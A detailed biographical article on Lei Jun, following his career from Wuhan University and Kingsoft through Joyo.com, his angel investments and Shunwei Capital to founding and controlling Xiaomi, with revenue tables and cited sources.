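# Lei Jun's career, from Wuhan University and Kingsoft to Xiaomi and the National People's Congress

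## What did Lei Jun do at Wuhan University and Kingsoft?

Lei Jun (born December 1969) is a Chinese programmer, executive and investor, best known as the founder, chairman and chief executive of Xiaomi, which makes phones, household electronics and electric cars. Before Xiaomi, he spent sixteen years at Kingsoft, the software company behind the WPS office suite. He ran Kingsoft from 1998 to 2007 and has chaired it since 2011. He also founded the online shop Joyo.com and invested his own money in young internet companies. Since 2013 he has been a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's national legislature.

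Lei is the main source on his student years, and he usually tells them as a story with a moral. Company filings establish the dates and financial figures for Kingsoft from 1998 onwards.

### Wuhan University, 1987 to 1991

Lei entered Wuhan University's computer science department in 1987. In the library he found *Fire in the Valley*, a book about Steve Jobs and other founders of Silicon Valley companies. He recalled in two speeches that he then resolved to found a great company. In his annual speech of 14 August 2023, which ganhuoku.cn (2023) reproduces in full, he said he walked round the sports field all night afterwards. In *Have Faith in Your Dreams and Stick to Them*, a commencement address at the university, Lei (2015) mentioned only a few laps to calm down.

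As a first-year student from a county town, Lei had no way to act on it, so he set himself the smaller goal of earning four years of credits in two. Wuhan University was one of the first in China to adopt a credit system, which let students take extra courses. Lei said in 2023 that he knocked on older students' doors until he found some from his home area, who told him which courses were hard and which had to come first, and gave him their used textbooks and notes. He taught himself much of the material by reading each book through several times and skipping whatever he could not follow. With twice the courses, some of his lectures clashed, so when he did attend, he sat in the front row and asked questions to keep lecturers from thinking he missed classes out of laziness.

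Lei earned all his credits in two years but did not receive his bachelor's degree until July 1991, although popular accounts often say he graduated in two years. *スマホチャレンジャー小米の競争戦略* (徐, 2015), a Japanese academic article on Xiaomi's strategy, explains that having all the credits did not entitle him to graduate early. Xiaomi's official biography, *Lei Jun*, and Kingsoft's *Board of Directors* page both give the July 1991 date, and Lei told the graduates of 2015 that he had attended his own ceremony 24 years before. He spent the time he had gained on software.

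Lei's whole year at Wuhan University shared one minicomputer with about twenty terminals, and each student got two two-hour tickets a week. He waited at the door to take the places of students who didn't turn up. He wrote his programs on paper beforehand so that he only had to type them in, and during lectures he practised typing on a paper rubbing of a keyboard stuck to his desk. When he had no computer to use, he would close the textbook and rewrite its sample programs by hand until his versions were as good as the originals. A lecturer later put one of his first-year Pascal exercises into a new edition of the course textbook.

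In his second year he wrote RI, a small memory-management tool for DOS, the text-based operating system then used on personal computers. It became popular among Chinese users, Lei said in 2023, and he released all of its source code. He had also written an early antivirus program during China's first large outbreak of computer viruses, and Professor Zhang Dexiang suggested that he turn what he had learned into a paper. By Lei's account, the journal *Computer Research and Development* accepted it after about six months, in about 1990, and published it in August 1992, a year after he had left the university. Wang and Guo (2017), however, write in *Lei Jun*, a university news report, that he published it as a second-year student.

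### BITLOK and Sanse

Lei often went to a street of electronics shops near Wuhan University for the computers. In the spring of 1989 he met Wang Quanguo, a graduate four years his senior who taught at the university and worked at a network equipment company owned by the university. Lei wrote programs on the company's demonstration machines and looked after customers in return for a boxed lunch. That summer the two spent fifteen days writing an encryption program there after closing time, working until three or four in the morning and sleeping on the office sofas.

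The product, BITLOK, protected commercial software against copying, so its customers were other programmers. 徐 names Kingsoft and the accounting software maker Yonyou among them. Lei said BITLOK cost a little over 2,000 yuan and stayed on sale for six or seven years. 徐 puts the earnings at 1 million yuan and says version 1.0 ran on more than a million computers. At that price, 1 million yuan is about 500 sales, so both figures can be right only if most of those computers ran other companies' products with BITLOK inside.

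Lei credits BITLOK's sales to Wang, who had the maturity, experience and contacts that Lei lacked at nineteen. He concluded that it is best to work with friends whose strengths differ from one's own. The product also deserves some of the credit. Chinese software firms were losing sales to pirates and needed the protection BITLOK offered, and Lei and Wang kept improving it (徐 counts more than twenty revisions of the first version alone).

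Sanse ("three colours") had no such product. An older student invited Lei to join the company in August 1990. The four friends were too polite to discuss shares, so they took 25% each, and they rented a hotel room as an office. Because nobody had final authority, they elected a chairman to settle matters, then replaced him several times in a few months, until everyone except Lei had held the post. Lei was the youngest, and his business card listed him as technical director. The company sold computers, wrote software, and typed and photocopied documents. 徐 gives a slightly different account, in which there were three founders and the business was built on imitating another firm's add-on card for Chinese characters.

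Money came in at first, then stopped. When the company could no longer pay wages, one founder won meal tickets from the canteen cooks at mahjong, which fed the others until the cooks refused to play. The partners wound up the company (徐 says after half a year), and Lei took his share of the assets, a 286 computer, back to the university. In 2023 he said that they had not settled who was in charge or what business they were in, and that their technical skill had not made up for their ignorance of commerce.

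### Kingsoft against Microsoft

After graduating, Lei went to work at a state research institute in Beijing. At a computer exhibition in November 1991 he met Qiu Bojun, the programmer who had started Kingsoft in 1988, and about two months later Qiu offered him a job. Lei became the company's sixth employee and head of its research and development in Beijing. Kingsoft nevertheless calls him a co-founder, probably because he part-owned the present holding company when it was formed in March 1998. *歷史及公司架構*, the history chapter of Kingsoft's 2007 prospectus, lists the stakes at that time as 40% for Qiu, 23% for Lei, and 37% for the vehicle of a third founder, Zhang Xuanlong.

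Qiu had written the first WPS, about 100,000 lines of code, alone in a Shenzhen hotel room over four months. It went on sale in 1989 and at its height held more than 90% of the Chinese market, according to *WPS何以逆势翻盘*, 佘's history of the product for the *Economic Daily*. Kingsoft then ran into three problems at nearly the same time. In 1994 Microsoft proposed that WPS and Word should be able to read each other's files, and Kingsoft agreed. 徐 writes that Lei saw the offer as a chance to learn from a world leader, but 徐 calls it a trap because WPS was the one with users to lose. In 1995 Microsoft released Windows 95, while WPS still ran on DOS. Piracy was also widespread. Microsoft could cover its losses in China with profits from elsewhere, but Kingsoft depended on domestic sales. Qiu sold his villa to pay the staff.

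Lei tried to compete with Microsoft by building Pangu, an office suite for Windows. The details are poorly documented. BestHub, a website for software developers, says more than twenty programmers built the package, which Kingsoft launched in 1995 with a word processor, a spreadsheet, a dictionary and a business card manager. It failed commercially. BestHub lists several reasons, including unfinished features, effort spread over too many components, and a new name that gave up the reputation of WPS. The new name is the most important of these, because a familiar brand was the one advantage Kingsoft still had over Microsoft.

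In April 1996 Lei offered to resign. Qiu refused and gave him six months' leave. Gizchina's *Lei Jun was not interested in Tencent QQ* (2022), a summary of Lei's annual speech that year, reports that he lost to Microsoft in 1996, became addicted to the internet and moderated an online bulletin board.

### Chief executive, 1998 to 2007

Kingsoft survived by selling other products. It released its first computer game in 1996 and its Powerword dictionary in 1997. In October 1997, by 徐's account, it released a Windows version of WPS for just 28 yuan. According to the prospectus, the computer maker Lenovo agreed in October 1998 to pay US$4.5 million for 30% of Kingsoft, which implies that the whole company was worth US$15 million. Lei's share fell to 16.1%, and he became chief executive in the same year.

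Under Lei, Kingsoft added utilities, then security software in 2000 and online games in 2003, beginning with *JX Online*, a martial-arts role-playing game. Lei also chaired Joyo.com, which grew out of Kingsoft in these years. WPS continued to drain Kingsoft's resources. Late in 2001 the Chinese government began buying licensed software on a large scale, and Kingsoft won an order for 11,143 copies from the city of Beijing, but customers complained that the program crashed their system disks. In 2002, when it had 35 million yuan in the bank, the company decided to discard the old code and start again. A state research programme helped fund the rewrite, which took three years and 5 million lines of code. Its main purpose was to make WPS look and behave so much like Microsoft Office that users could switch without noticing.

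Kingsoft gave away the personal edition of WPS 2005. Zhang Qingyuan, who led the technical work, told 佘 that Lei had advised this because piracy had already made the home market worthless. People downloaded 38 million copies in three months. Businesses and government offices still paid, and they were easier to persuade once their employees knew the program.

The accounts show what was paying for all this. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2007* (2008).

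| Year | Games | Application software | Total revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 58.3 | 53.0 | 112.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 133.9 | 80.3 | 215.2 | 34.4 |
| 2006 | 215.4 | 98.4 | 316.4 | 99.1 |
| 2007 | 396.4 | 156.5 | 556.6 | 155.5 |

Games supplied about half of Kingsoft's revenue in 2004 and 71% in 2007, when Lei had been chief executive for nine years. The company also made application software, including a word processor, but the report emphasizes internet security within that business. By the end of 2007, 7.6 million people a day were paying for the security software.

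In August 2006 a Singapore state fund, Intel and the private equity fund New Horizon bought a combined 29.9% of Kingsoft for US$50 million, a price that put the company at roughly eleven times its 1998 value. Kingsoft's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 October 2007, according to its annual report (徐 gives 16 October). FinanceAsia's *Kingsoft raises $99 million from IPO* reports that 213.3 million shares sold for HK$768 million, at HK$3.60 each, the top of the price range. One investor recalled that the whole investor lunch focused on online games. Kingsoft itself received HK$649.1 million after costs. Lei kept 14.9% of the company and Qiu 20.7%, according to Kingsoft's *控股股東及主要股東*, the prospectus chapter on controlling shareholders.

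### The resignation

That December Lei gave up his posts as chief executive, chief technology officer and president. The public explanation was his health. Kingsoft's board page now gives no reason, and Lei told the Wuhan graduates in 2015 that he had "retired" once the company was listed. A 2014 magazine profile by Xuan was more critical, reporting that many observers thought Kingsoft had never reached the top tier in his sixteen years there because he stayed with packaged software while others moved to the internet, and that by the time he tackled both he had missed the best years.

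These accounts can all be partly true, but health alone looks weak as an explanation, because Lei remained an executive director until August 2008. In that same year, 徐 writes, he became chairman of UCWeb, a mobile internet company in which he had invested. His own account, that the listing finished a job that had taken most of his adult life, fits the timing better. An agreement with the 2006 investors barred him and Qiu from owning or working for a competitor for up to three years after the listing, as long as both sides kept a minimum of shares. Qiu took over as chief executive.

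### Return as chairman

Lei came back on 5 July 2011, when he replaced Qiu as chairman. The post was non-executive because he had founded Xiaomi the year before and was about to sell its first phone. Zhang Hongjiang soon became Kingsoft's new chief executive.

According to BestHub, Kingsoft first closed or transferred side businesses so that it could concentrate on WPS, online games and antivirus software. It reorganised these three as subsidiaries. It completed the reorganisation of WPS in July 2012 with a management buyout, in which managers acquire a stake in their business and so share in its gains. In early 2012 Kingsoft set up Kingsoft Cloud to sell online storage and computing, with Xiaomi among its first partners.

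Kingsoft (2013) announced in March that its 2012 revenue had risen 38% to 1,411 million yuan and its profit 33% to 433 million. Application software grew by 67% and games by 23%, which suggests that the reorganised businesses were not just relying on *JX Online*. Lei's reforms were not the only cause of the growth, however. Kingsoft attributed part of the growth at WPS to the government's campaign against software piracy, which had nearly ended the product in the 1990s.

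WPS turned out to be the more valuable half of the company. In November 2019 its maker, Kingsoft Office, set terms to raise 4.63 billion yuan in a separate Shanghai listing by selling 101 million shares at 45.86 yuan each, according to Caixin Global's *Kingsoft Office Targets $660 Million as It Moves Toward Listing* (2019). That was more than twice the 2 billion yuan proposed in May, and it valued the business at about 21 billion yuan. Kingsoft's *Annual Report 2022* shows that office software revenue rose from 1.1 billion yuan in 2018, less than half of games revenue, to 3.9 billion in 2022. It overtook games in 2021 and made up 51% of the group's total in 2022. By then, nearly 30 million people in mainland China were paying for a subscription.

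Kingsoft Cloud has been less successful. Lei became its chairman in April 2015, and it listed separately in May 2020. Kingsoft kept a large stake, which it wrote down so heavily in 2022 that the group reported a loss of 6 billion yuan for its shareholders, even though the group's operating profit rose by 37% that year.

Lei resigned from Kingsoft Cloud's board on 25 March 2026, and Zou Tao, the vice chairman, became chairman. The stated reason was other work commitments, Lee reported for the business site Bamboo Works. No obvious crisis prompted his departure, and on the day of the announcement the company reported record quarterly revenue of 2.76 billion yuan and a smaller loss than a year earlier. Lau (2026) found in *Life without Lei Jun* that the trend continued in the first half of 2026, when revenue rose by a third to 5.78 billion yuan and the loss shrank by 43% to 437 million.

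Lei is still Kingsoft's chairman and a non-executive director. He heads its nomination committee and sits on its pay committee. He has also been a director of Kingsoft Office since December 2011. Zou, who joined Kingsoft in 1998 to work on the Powerword dictionary, has been its chief executive since 2016.

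## What did he do as founder of Joyo.com and as an investor?

Lei built his first business outside software, Joyo.com, while he was still running Kingsoft. It started there as a download site and grew into one of China's leading online bookshops. He began buying stakes in other people's companies in 2004, and investing was his main occupation for three years after he left Kingsoft in 2007.

### Joyo.com

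Joyo first offered software downloads and computing news. It also put software on CDs for offline use, and according to Wikipedia's *Amazon China* these discs made it well known. In 2000 it dropped the downloads and reopened as an online bookshop.

Accounts differ on who founded Joyo.com and when. Xiaomi, in its official biography of Lei, says he founded it in 2000. Amazon (2004) dated the company to May 2000 and called Lei its "founder and chairman". Others say Kingsoft founded it in 1999. The dates are consistent if Kingsoft ran the download site in 1999 and the shop opened in May 2000. The disagreement over the founder is partly about wording, since Lei was Kingsoft's chief executive at the time. He may well have led the project, but he did not own most of it. Kingsoft was the largest shareholder. Another large shareholder was Legend Capital, an investment firm from the same group as Lenovo,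 which was an investor in Kingsoft.

Joyo sold books, music, videos and DVDs, and later software, toys, gifts and beauty products. It served Beijing first, then added Shanghai and, in April 2003, Guangzhou. By 2004 it had a fulfilment centre in each city, supplying 30 delivery centres, according to an Amazon spokeswoman in Search Engine Journal's *Amazon to Purchase Chinese Retailer Joyo.com* (2004). Sales rose from 56 million yuan in 2001 to 150 million in 2003, when Joyo made its first profit.

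That September the American investment firm Tiger bought about a fifth of the company. Wikipedia gives the price as US$52 million, which looks wrong because it would value Joyo at US$260 million, more than three times what Amazon paid a year later. If the price was 52 million yuan, Joyo was worth about US$31 million, and Amazon's later price makes sense.

Amazon announced on 19 August 2004 that it would buy Joyo.com for about US$75 million, and it completed the purchase on 7 September. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2004) puts the final price at US$74.2 million, including US$72.4 million in cash. Of the total, US$68.4 million was goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the assets, so Amazon was paying mostly for a place in the Chinese market.

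Lei called the sale a recognition of what Joyo had accomplished. A shortage of money is a more likely reason, although this is an inference from the accounts. An online shop needs warehouses and stock, and Joyo's sales in 2003 already exceeded Kingsoft's revenue in 2004. Kingsoft was also paying to rewrite WPS and develop online games. Amazon's offer was worth roughly 620 million yuan, more than five times Kingsoft's yearly revenue.

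Forbes' *Xiaomi's Lei Jun* (2012) describes the sale as Lei's "first big score". But the US$75 million was the price of the whole company, and Kingsoft's stake was larger than any he held directly. Kingsoft's 2004 profit was far too small to include the proceeds, which probably went to the owners of its holding company rather than into the software business.

Joyo's president, Lin Shuixing, and its executive vice president, Chen Nian, resigned in April 2005, when Amazon brought in new managers. Amazon renamed the site Joyo Amazon in June 2007 (Amazon, 2007) and dropped the Joyo name in 2011. The business never caught up with Alibaba and JD.com, which usually delivered faster and more cheaply. By the time Amazon closed its domestic Chinese marketplace in July 2019, its market share was below 1%. Amazon continued to sell imported goods to Chinese customers, and it closed its Chinese Kindle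 bookshop in June 2023.

### Angel investing

An angel investor puts his own money into a very young company in return for shares. Quartz's *Xiaomi IPO CEO Lei Jun's China tech empire goes way beyond smartphones* reports a 2016 speech in Tianjin in which Lei said he had started in about 2007, when he had no plans for a new business and saw that founders had almost nowhere to raise their first one or two million yuan. But he had already made his first deal in 2004, when he contributed almost 4.2 million yuan to help set up the payments company Lakala, according to Zhu and Yang's (2018) profile for Yicai Global, *A Dominant Figure in China's Internet Sector*. In the speech, Lei was probably referring to the time when investing became his main work.

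He has said that he backs people, not ideas, and Zhu and Yang add that he considers execution scarcer than ideas. Most of his early investments were nevertheless in three fields he expected to grow: mobile internet, online shopping and online communities. His preference for people shows in his backing of Chen Nian, who founded Vancl, an online clothing shop, after leaving Joyo. Lei told Forbes that he dressed casually at Xiaomi's launches to advertise Vancl's clothes. It is hard to judge from outside how well he picks founders, because success makes almost any founder look like a good choice.

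Lei did more than supply money. At YY and UCWeb, his two best-known investments, he became chairman.

### YY

YY began in 2005 as a gaming website and became a service for group voice chat and live video. Lei invested about US$1 million that year, and according to press reports, his shares were worth US$129 million when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2012. That is about 129 times his investment, equivalent to roughly doubling the money every year for seven years.

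Company documents support a figure somewhat lower than US$129 million. JOYY (then called YY) reported in its listing prospectus that Lei held 215,241,483 shares, or 23.7% of the company, before the listing. YY Inc. (2012) set the price at US$10.50 for every twenty shares, so his holding was worth US$113 million. This matches the 112-fold return that Zhu and Yang give. The higher figure probably reflects a rise in the market price in the days after the listing.

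Lei also received 29,678,483 of those shares in 2010 for signing employment and share agreements. They were pay for his work as chairman, so they are not part of the return on his US$1 million.

| Basis | Value at listing | Multiple of US$1 million | Yearly return over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | US$129 million | 129 | 100% |
| All his shares at the listing price | US$113 million | 113 | 96% |
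| The same, without the 2010 shares | US$97 million | 97 | 92% |

Even the last row assumes he put in no more money before the listing. All three values were also unrealised, because Lei kept his shares. An affiliate of his bought another 10 million shares in the offering for about US$5.25 million, and at the end of 2012 he held 20.7% of the company, according to FinancialReports' *Schedule 13G* (2013), a copy of his filing with the US regulator.

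The prospectus describes Lei as a co-founder, and his shareholding fits that description. He and David Li, the chief executive, held the same number of shares before the listing. Both had received shares in 2010, but Lei's grant was more than twice as large as Li's, which suggests that the company used the grants to make their holdings equal.

YY can't be assumed to be typical of Lei's investments, because it is known for having succeeded, and failed start-ups get much less press. Quartz cites a count of 33 angel investments by January 2018. If Lei had put US$1 million into each in 2005 and all but YY had failed, he would have turned US$33 million into US$129 million by 2012, a return of about 21% a year, compared with 100% for YY alone. His actual return depends on what he paid for all 33 and what became of them. Lei has compared angel investing to a lottery in which "most capital never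 comes back".

YY Inc. (2016) announced on 17 August that Lei had resigned as chairman and director to concentrate on Xiaomi. He remained a large shareholder but handed his voting rights to Li, who succeeded him. Ting Li has been chairperson since August 2024, according to JOYY's *Ting Li*, though some biographies still list Lei as YY's chairman.

### UCWeb

UCWeb made a browser for mobile phones. Lei invested in 2007 and became its chairman in 2008. Quartz reports that he paid about US$4 million for 20% of the company, while Zhu and Yang put his investment at 4 million yuan, then worth a little over US$500,000. One of these figures is probably in the wrong currency.

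The difference greatly affects the return. According to Quartz, Alibaba eventually paid roughly US$4 billion for UCWeb. A 20% stake would be worth US$800 million, which is 200 times an investment of US$4 million but about 1,500 times one of 4 million yuan. Lei has spoken of making a 1,000-fold return, and if he meant UCWeb, the figure in yuan fits better. Both multiples are too high if later investors diluted his 20% stake, as they usually do.

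Alibaba bought UCWeb in stages. It first invested in 2009 and held about 66% by June 2014, when Alibaba Group (2014) announced that it would buy the rest with shares and cash. The total price is uncertain because Alibaba said only that the deal was bigger than Baidu's US$1.9 billion purchase of 91 Wireless. Gulf Times' *Alibaba to fully acquire Internet firm UCWeb* reports that Reuters used this comparison to calculate that the last third had cost more than US$630 million. The US$4 billion figure is possible, but Alibaba's statement supports only a minimum of about half that amount.

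Lei is also no longer chairman of UCWeb. In the 2014 announcement, Alibaba Group named Yu Yongfu as UCWeb's chairman and chief executive, so Lei had given up the post by then. Xiaomi now lists YY and UCWeb only as companies in which he invested.

### Shunwei Capital

In 2011, the year after he founded Xiaomi, Lei set up the venture capital firm Shunwei Capital with Tuck Lye Koh. It invests mostly money from state funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Koh, a Singaporean, had worked for GIC, the Singapore state fund that bought into Kingsoft in 2006, and he sat on Kingsoft's board until 2008. The firm's name comes from a Chinese idiom about going along with a trend.

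Shunwei started with US$225 million and managed about US$3 billion by 2023. It had invested in 270 companies by January 2018, and between January 2019 and May 2020 it was the ninth most active venture capital firm in China. It invests in fields such as telecommunications, digital media, games, financial technology and internet services for rural areas. Its successes include TikTok's owner ByteDance and the video app Kuaishou. It also backed the bicycle-sharing company Ofo, which by the end of 2018 could not refund its users' deposits.

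Most of Shunwei's investments are in China, but it has also backed companies in Indonesia and India, including the Indian food delivery company Zomato. After Chinese and Indian troops clashed on the border in 2020, it sold its Indian holdings and dropped its plans there.

### Investing alongside Xiaomi

China Daily names Shunwei among the early investors in Xiaomi. Shunwei and Xiaomi have also invested together, for example putting US$300 million into the video site iQiyi. Many of their other investments are in companies that make devices for Xiaomi to sell, which gives Lei a conflict of interest. As Xiaomi's chief executive he should want to pay suppliers as little as possible, but as a partner in Shunwei he gains when those suppliers do well.

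Suppose Shunwei owns 20% of a company that sells Xiaomi 10 million wristbands a year, and Xiaomi pays 5 yuan too much for each. The supplier gains 50 million yuan a year at Xiaomi's expense. If investors value the supplier at 20 times its profit, its value rises by 1 billion yuan, and Shunwei's stake rises by 200 million.

Lei himself would lose money by arranging this. Forbes reported in 2012 that he owned more than 30% of Xiaomi, and on the same valuation his share of Xiaomi's loss would be 300 million yuan, more than Shunwei's whole gain. But Shunwei's outside investors would profit at the expense of Xiaomi's other shareholders.

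A more serious problem is that when Lei hears of a promising start-up, he can choose whether to bring it to Xiaomi, Shunwei or both, and Xiaomi's shareholders never learn of the deals it wasn't offered. Shunwei can also own part of a company that competes with Xiaomi. It backed the electric car makers Nio and Xpeng years before Xiaomi began making cars.

Quartz reports that Xiaomi bought 3% of Kingsoft in 2015, which brought Lei's stake to 29.9%. Hong Kong's takeover code normally requires an offer for the whole company at 30%. The purchase strengthened Lei's hold on Kingsoft, which he chaired, using money from Xiaomi, where he was chief executive.

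Since Xiaomi listed in Hong Kong in July 2018, it has had to disclose some of these dealings. Under the stock exchange's rules, directors and companies in which they hold 30% or more are "connected persons". Xiaomi must announce sizeable deals with them and put the largest to a vote of shareholders who have no stake in the deal. It must also set a yearly limit on regular purchases from them, and its independent directors and auditors review the dealings each year.

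These rules do not cover Xiaomi suppliers backed by Shunwei well. A venture fund usually buys much less than 30% of a company, so a supplier can have Shunwei as a shareholder, depend on Xiaomi for most of its sales and still not count as connected. The main safeguard is then the rule that a director may not vote on a contract in which he has a material interest, but this rule helps only if the contract is large enough to come before the board.

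## How did he start Xiaomi, and what has he made of it?

Xiaomi released software before it had a phone of its own. It showed its first phone in August 2011, sixteen months after its founding. By 2025 its yearly revenue had reached 457 billion yuan.

### The founders and their money

Xiaomi gives its founding date as 6 April 2010, although its holding company dates from 5 January of that year. In its 2018 prospectus, Xiaomi named Lei as founder and seven other people as co-founders, but some sources list only seven founders in all. Those lists usually leave out Wang Chuan, who was running his own company, Duokan, and joined Xiaomi only in November 2012 to lead its television business.

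Six of the eight founders were engineers and two were designers. Lin Bin, who became president, had worked at Microsoft for eleven years and at Google for four. Hong Feng also came from Google, and Wong Kong Kat from Microsoft. Liu De taught industrial design, and Li Wanqiang had worked under Lei at Kingsoft. Zhou Guangping, from Motorola's research centre in Beijing, knew how to build a phone, which Lei did not. Lei's choice of partners follows the lesson he drew from BITLOK about complementary strengths.

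Xiaomi was tiny in April 2010. Of the six founders still in management in 2018, only Lei and Li had joined by that April, according to the joining dates the company listed. Lin followed in May, Liu in September and Hong in December.

The founders funded Xiaomi themselves at first. The earliest outside investor was Morningside, a venture capital firm co-founded by Liu Qin, who already sat on the board of YY, a company Lei had invested in. The first funding round, agreed in September 2010, raised US$10.25 million. When Xiaomi listed, Lei held almost a third of the shares from that round, so he was probably one of the round's main investors. The venture firms Qiming and IDG also invested, as did Shunwei.

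ChinaFile's *Cash for China's Homegrown Smartphone* (2012), a translated Caixin report, puts Xiaomi's early funding at US$41 million in 2010 and US$90 million a year later. The sums are right, but each combines more than one round. Xiaomi reported four rounds up to September 2011 totaling US$41.1 million, and two more totaling US$90.1 million. It raised about US$1.58 billion across all nine rounds before it went public.

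### Software first, then a phone

Xiaomi released MIUI, its version of the Android operating system, on 16 August 2010. People could install it on phones from other makers, so Xiaomi could find its first users without a factory or a supply of parts. Starting with software also suited the team, which at first had much less strength in hardware. Yan Kesheng, a mechanical engineer from Motorola who worked on the first phone, did not join until October.

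MIUI also gave Xiaomi a group of likely customers. Users reported faults and suggested features on the company's online forum, and Xiaomi released a new test version every week. By the time the phone was ready, the company had a year of user comments and an audience it could reach without advertising.

At the company's first annual meeting, early in 2011, Lei told about a hundred employees and their families that he wanted to sell a top phone for US$300 when similar ones cost more than US$600. The Mi 1 cost 1,999 yuan, a little over that target, and was the first phone in China with a dual-core processor to sell for under 2,000 yuan. Xiaomi had expected several years of losses, but ChinaFile reports that the company sold 3 million phones between 1 January and 12 June 2012 and that, by Lei's account, it broke even in February.

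### How the business makes money

Lei planned to sell hardware at close to cost and earn money from its users afterwards. At first Xiaomi sold its phones only online, which avoided the margins that wholesalers and shops take. It released many of them in short "flash sales", so little stock sat unsold. In Xiaomi's *Open Letter from Our Chairman*, published with the prospectus, Lei argued that production may account for only 10% of a product's total cost, and that companies should look for savings in the other 90%. His example was a shirt that costs US$15 to make and sells for US$150. The argument applies less well to phones, because their parts are expensive.

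Xiaomi passed the savings on in lower prices. It also kept most models on sale for about 18 months, longer than most competitors did. Components get cheaper over that time, so a phone that earns almost nothing at launch can make a profit later. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the antivirus company Qihoo 360, doubted that the margins were thin, and estimated in 2012 that the 1,999-yuan phone cost about 600 yuan to make. Xiaomi had not published its costs, but Zhou's company competed with Kingsoft, and Xiaomi's later accounts make such a large margin hard to believe.

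Each phone then brings in a user for Xiaomi's internet services. MIUI comes with Xiaomi's own app store, browser, and music and video apps, which earn money from advertising, games and subscriptions. A phone sold for 1,299 yuan at a net margin of 5% earns 65 yuan once, while the average user brought in 57.9 yuan of internet revenue in 2017 alone, twice as much as in 2015. Not all of that revenue is profit, but the services cost far less to supply than phones. In the first quarter of 2018 they made up 9.4% of revenue and 46.8% of gross profit, according to Xiaomi.

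Partner companies supply most of the other devices. Xiaomi invests in small manufacturers, helps design their products and sells them under its own name or through its shops. By March 2018 it had stakes in more than 210 companies, over 90 of which made smart devices or household goods. This way Xiaomi could add air purifiers and wristbands without building a department for each, and the devices gave phone owners a reason to stay with the brand.

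In April 2018 Lei promised that Xiaomi's net margin on hardware would never exceed 5% a year and that the company would return any excess to users. The promise required little change at the time, because hardware must already have earned less than the cap. Xiaomi's adjusted profit for 2017 was 5.4 billion yuan on revenue of 114.6 billion, or 4.7%, and that included its far more profitable internet services.

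### Growth, slump and recovery

Xiaomi's sales passed US$1 billion in 2012 and US$10 billion in 2014. The company sold 18.7 million phones in 2013 and more than 60 million in 2014, when it became the largest phone brand in mainland China. That December, investors valued it at more than US$45 billion.

Growth then stalled. Xiaomi missed its target of selling 80 million phones in 2015, and its phone revenue fell by 9% in 2016. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from the prospectus.

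| Year | Phones | Other devices | Internet services | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 53.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 66.8 |
| 2016 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 68.4 |
| 2017 | 80.6 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 114.6 |

The other two businesses kept total revenue from falling in 2016. The number of MIUI users also kept rising, because earlier buyers were still using their phones. This is the best evidence for Lei's model, which depends on earning money between phone purchases.

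Xiaomi attributed the slump to its investment in physical shops and to having grown too fast. Lei wrote in his letter that the company had deliberately slowed down to work on innovation, quality and supply, which seems a generous account of the fall in sales. The investment in shops looks more like a response to the problem than a cause of it, because competitors such as Oppo and Vivo were winning customers through shops in smaller cities, where Xiaomi had almost none. In May 2016, Lei took direct charge of phone development and supply from Zhou Guangping.

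Phone revenue rose by 65% in 2017, helped by sales abroad, and Xiaomi became the largest phone brand in India in the last quarter of the year. Lei wrote that, as far as he knew, no other smartphone company had ever recovered from a decline in sales. He was wrong, because Apple's iPhone sales also fell in 2016 and grew again in 2017, though much more slowly than Xiaomi's.

### The Hong Kong listing

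Xiaomi's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 July 2018, as Xiaomi (2018) had announced three days earlier. Lei had said in June 2012 that he had no plans to list the company within five years, and he did not list it in that time.

The offer raised US$4.72 billion at HK$17 a share, the bottom of the HK$17 to HK$22 range. About a third of the shares on sale belonged to existing investors, so Xiaomi received about two thirds of the money. At HK$17 a share, first-round investors' shares were worth more than 860 times what they had paid. Those who bought at the main price in the December 2014 round had gained about 7% in three and a half years.

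One reason for the low price was disagreement over what kind of company Xiaomi was. Lei called it an internet company, and investors usually pay more for those. At a press conference on 23 June, transcribed in KrASIA's *Here's what LEI Jun said at Xiaomi's Hong Kong IPO press conference*, he described it as a rare company that could do hardware, online retail and internet services. But phones still supplied 70% of its revenue.

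Caixin Global's *Xiaomi's IPO Pitch Stresses Global Expansion, Downplays Massive Losses* (2018) reports a loss of 44 billion yuan for 2017. Most of that loss arose because the accounts treated early investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. The shares converted into ordinary ones when Xiaomi listed, which ended these accounting losses.

### How Lei keeps control

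Xiaomi was the first company to list in Hong Kong under new rules that let some shares carry extra votes. Its Class A shares carry ten votes each and its Class B shares carry one. Only Lei and Lin Bin held Class A shares at the listing. Lei owned 29.4% of the company but controlled 55.2% of the votes, including a small number that other shareholders had assigned to him. The other shareholders together could not outvote him on ordinary decisions, such as whether he stayed on the board.

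Every share has only one vote when shareholders change the company's constitution, choose or remove independent directors, appoint auditors or wind up the company. Lei's extra votes end if he dies, leaves the board or becomes unable to serve, and he can't sell them or leave them to his heirs. Xiaomi warned investors in its prospectus that his interests might differ from theirs.

The arrangement is the opposite of the equal partnership at Sanse. It let Lei make expensive long-term decisions at Xiaomi, including the move into cars. It also leaves shareholders with little power to stop him if such a decision turns out badly.

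### The American blacklisting

On 14 January 2021, in the last week of Donald Trump's first term, the US Department of Defense put Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi shares from 15 March and later required them to sell any they owned. Xiaomi's share price fell by about 10% the next day.

The department's two main reasons were Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and a state award Lei had received in 2019 as an "outstanding builder of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Xiaomi denied any link to the Chinese military and sued.

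A federal judge in Washington, Rudolph Contreras, suspended the ban on 12 March, before it took effect. He found that the award had gone to about 500 entrepreneurs since 2004, including people in the infant formula business, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. In May the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. The department had offered almost no evidence connecting Xiaomi with the army, though the award shows that the Chinese state approved of Lei.

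The episode had a lasting effect on Xiaomi. Lei said in his 2024 annual speech that the board held an emergency meeting after the announcement, where a director asked what the company would do if it could no longer make phones and suggested looking into cars.

### Expensive phones and chips

More than three quarters of the phones Xiaomi sold between 2015 and 2017 cost 1,299 yuan or less. Lei wanted to sell expensive ones as well, beginning in 2020 with the Mi 10, which started at 3,999 yuan. The plan caused a dispute inside the company, because Xiaomi was known for low prices and its customers might not pay more. Lei insisted, and in February 2022 he set the goal of leading China's market for premium phones within three years.

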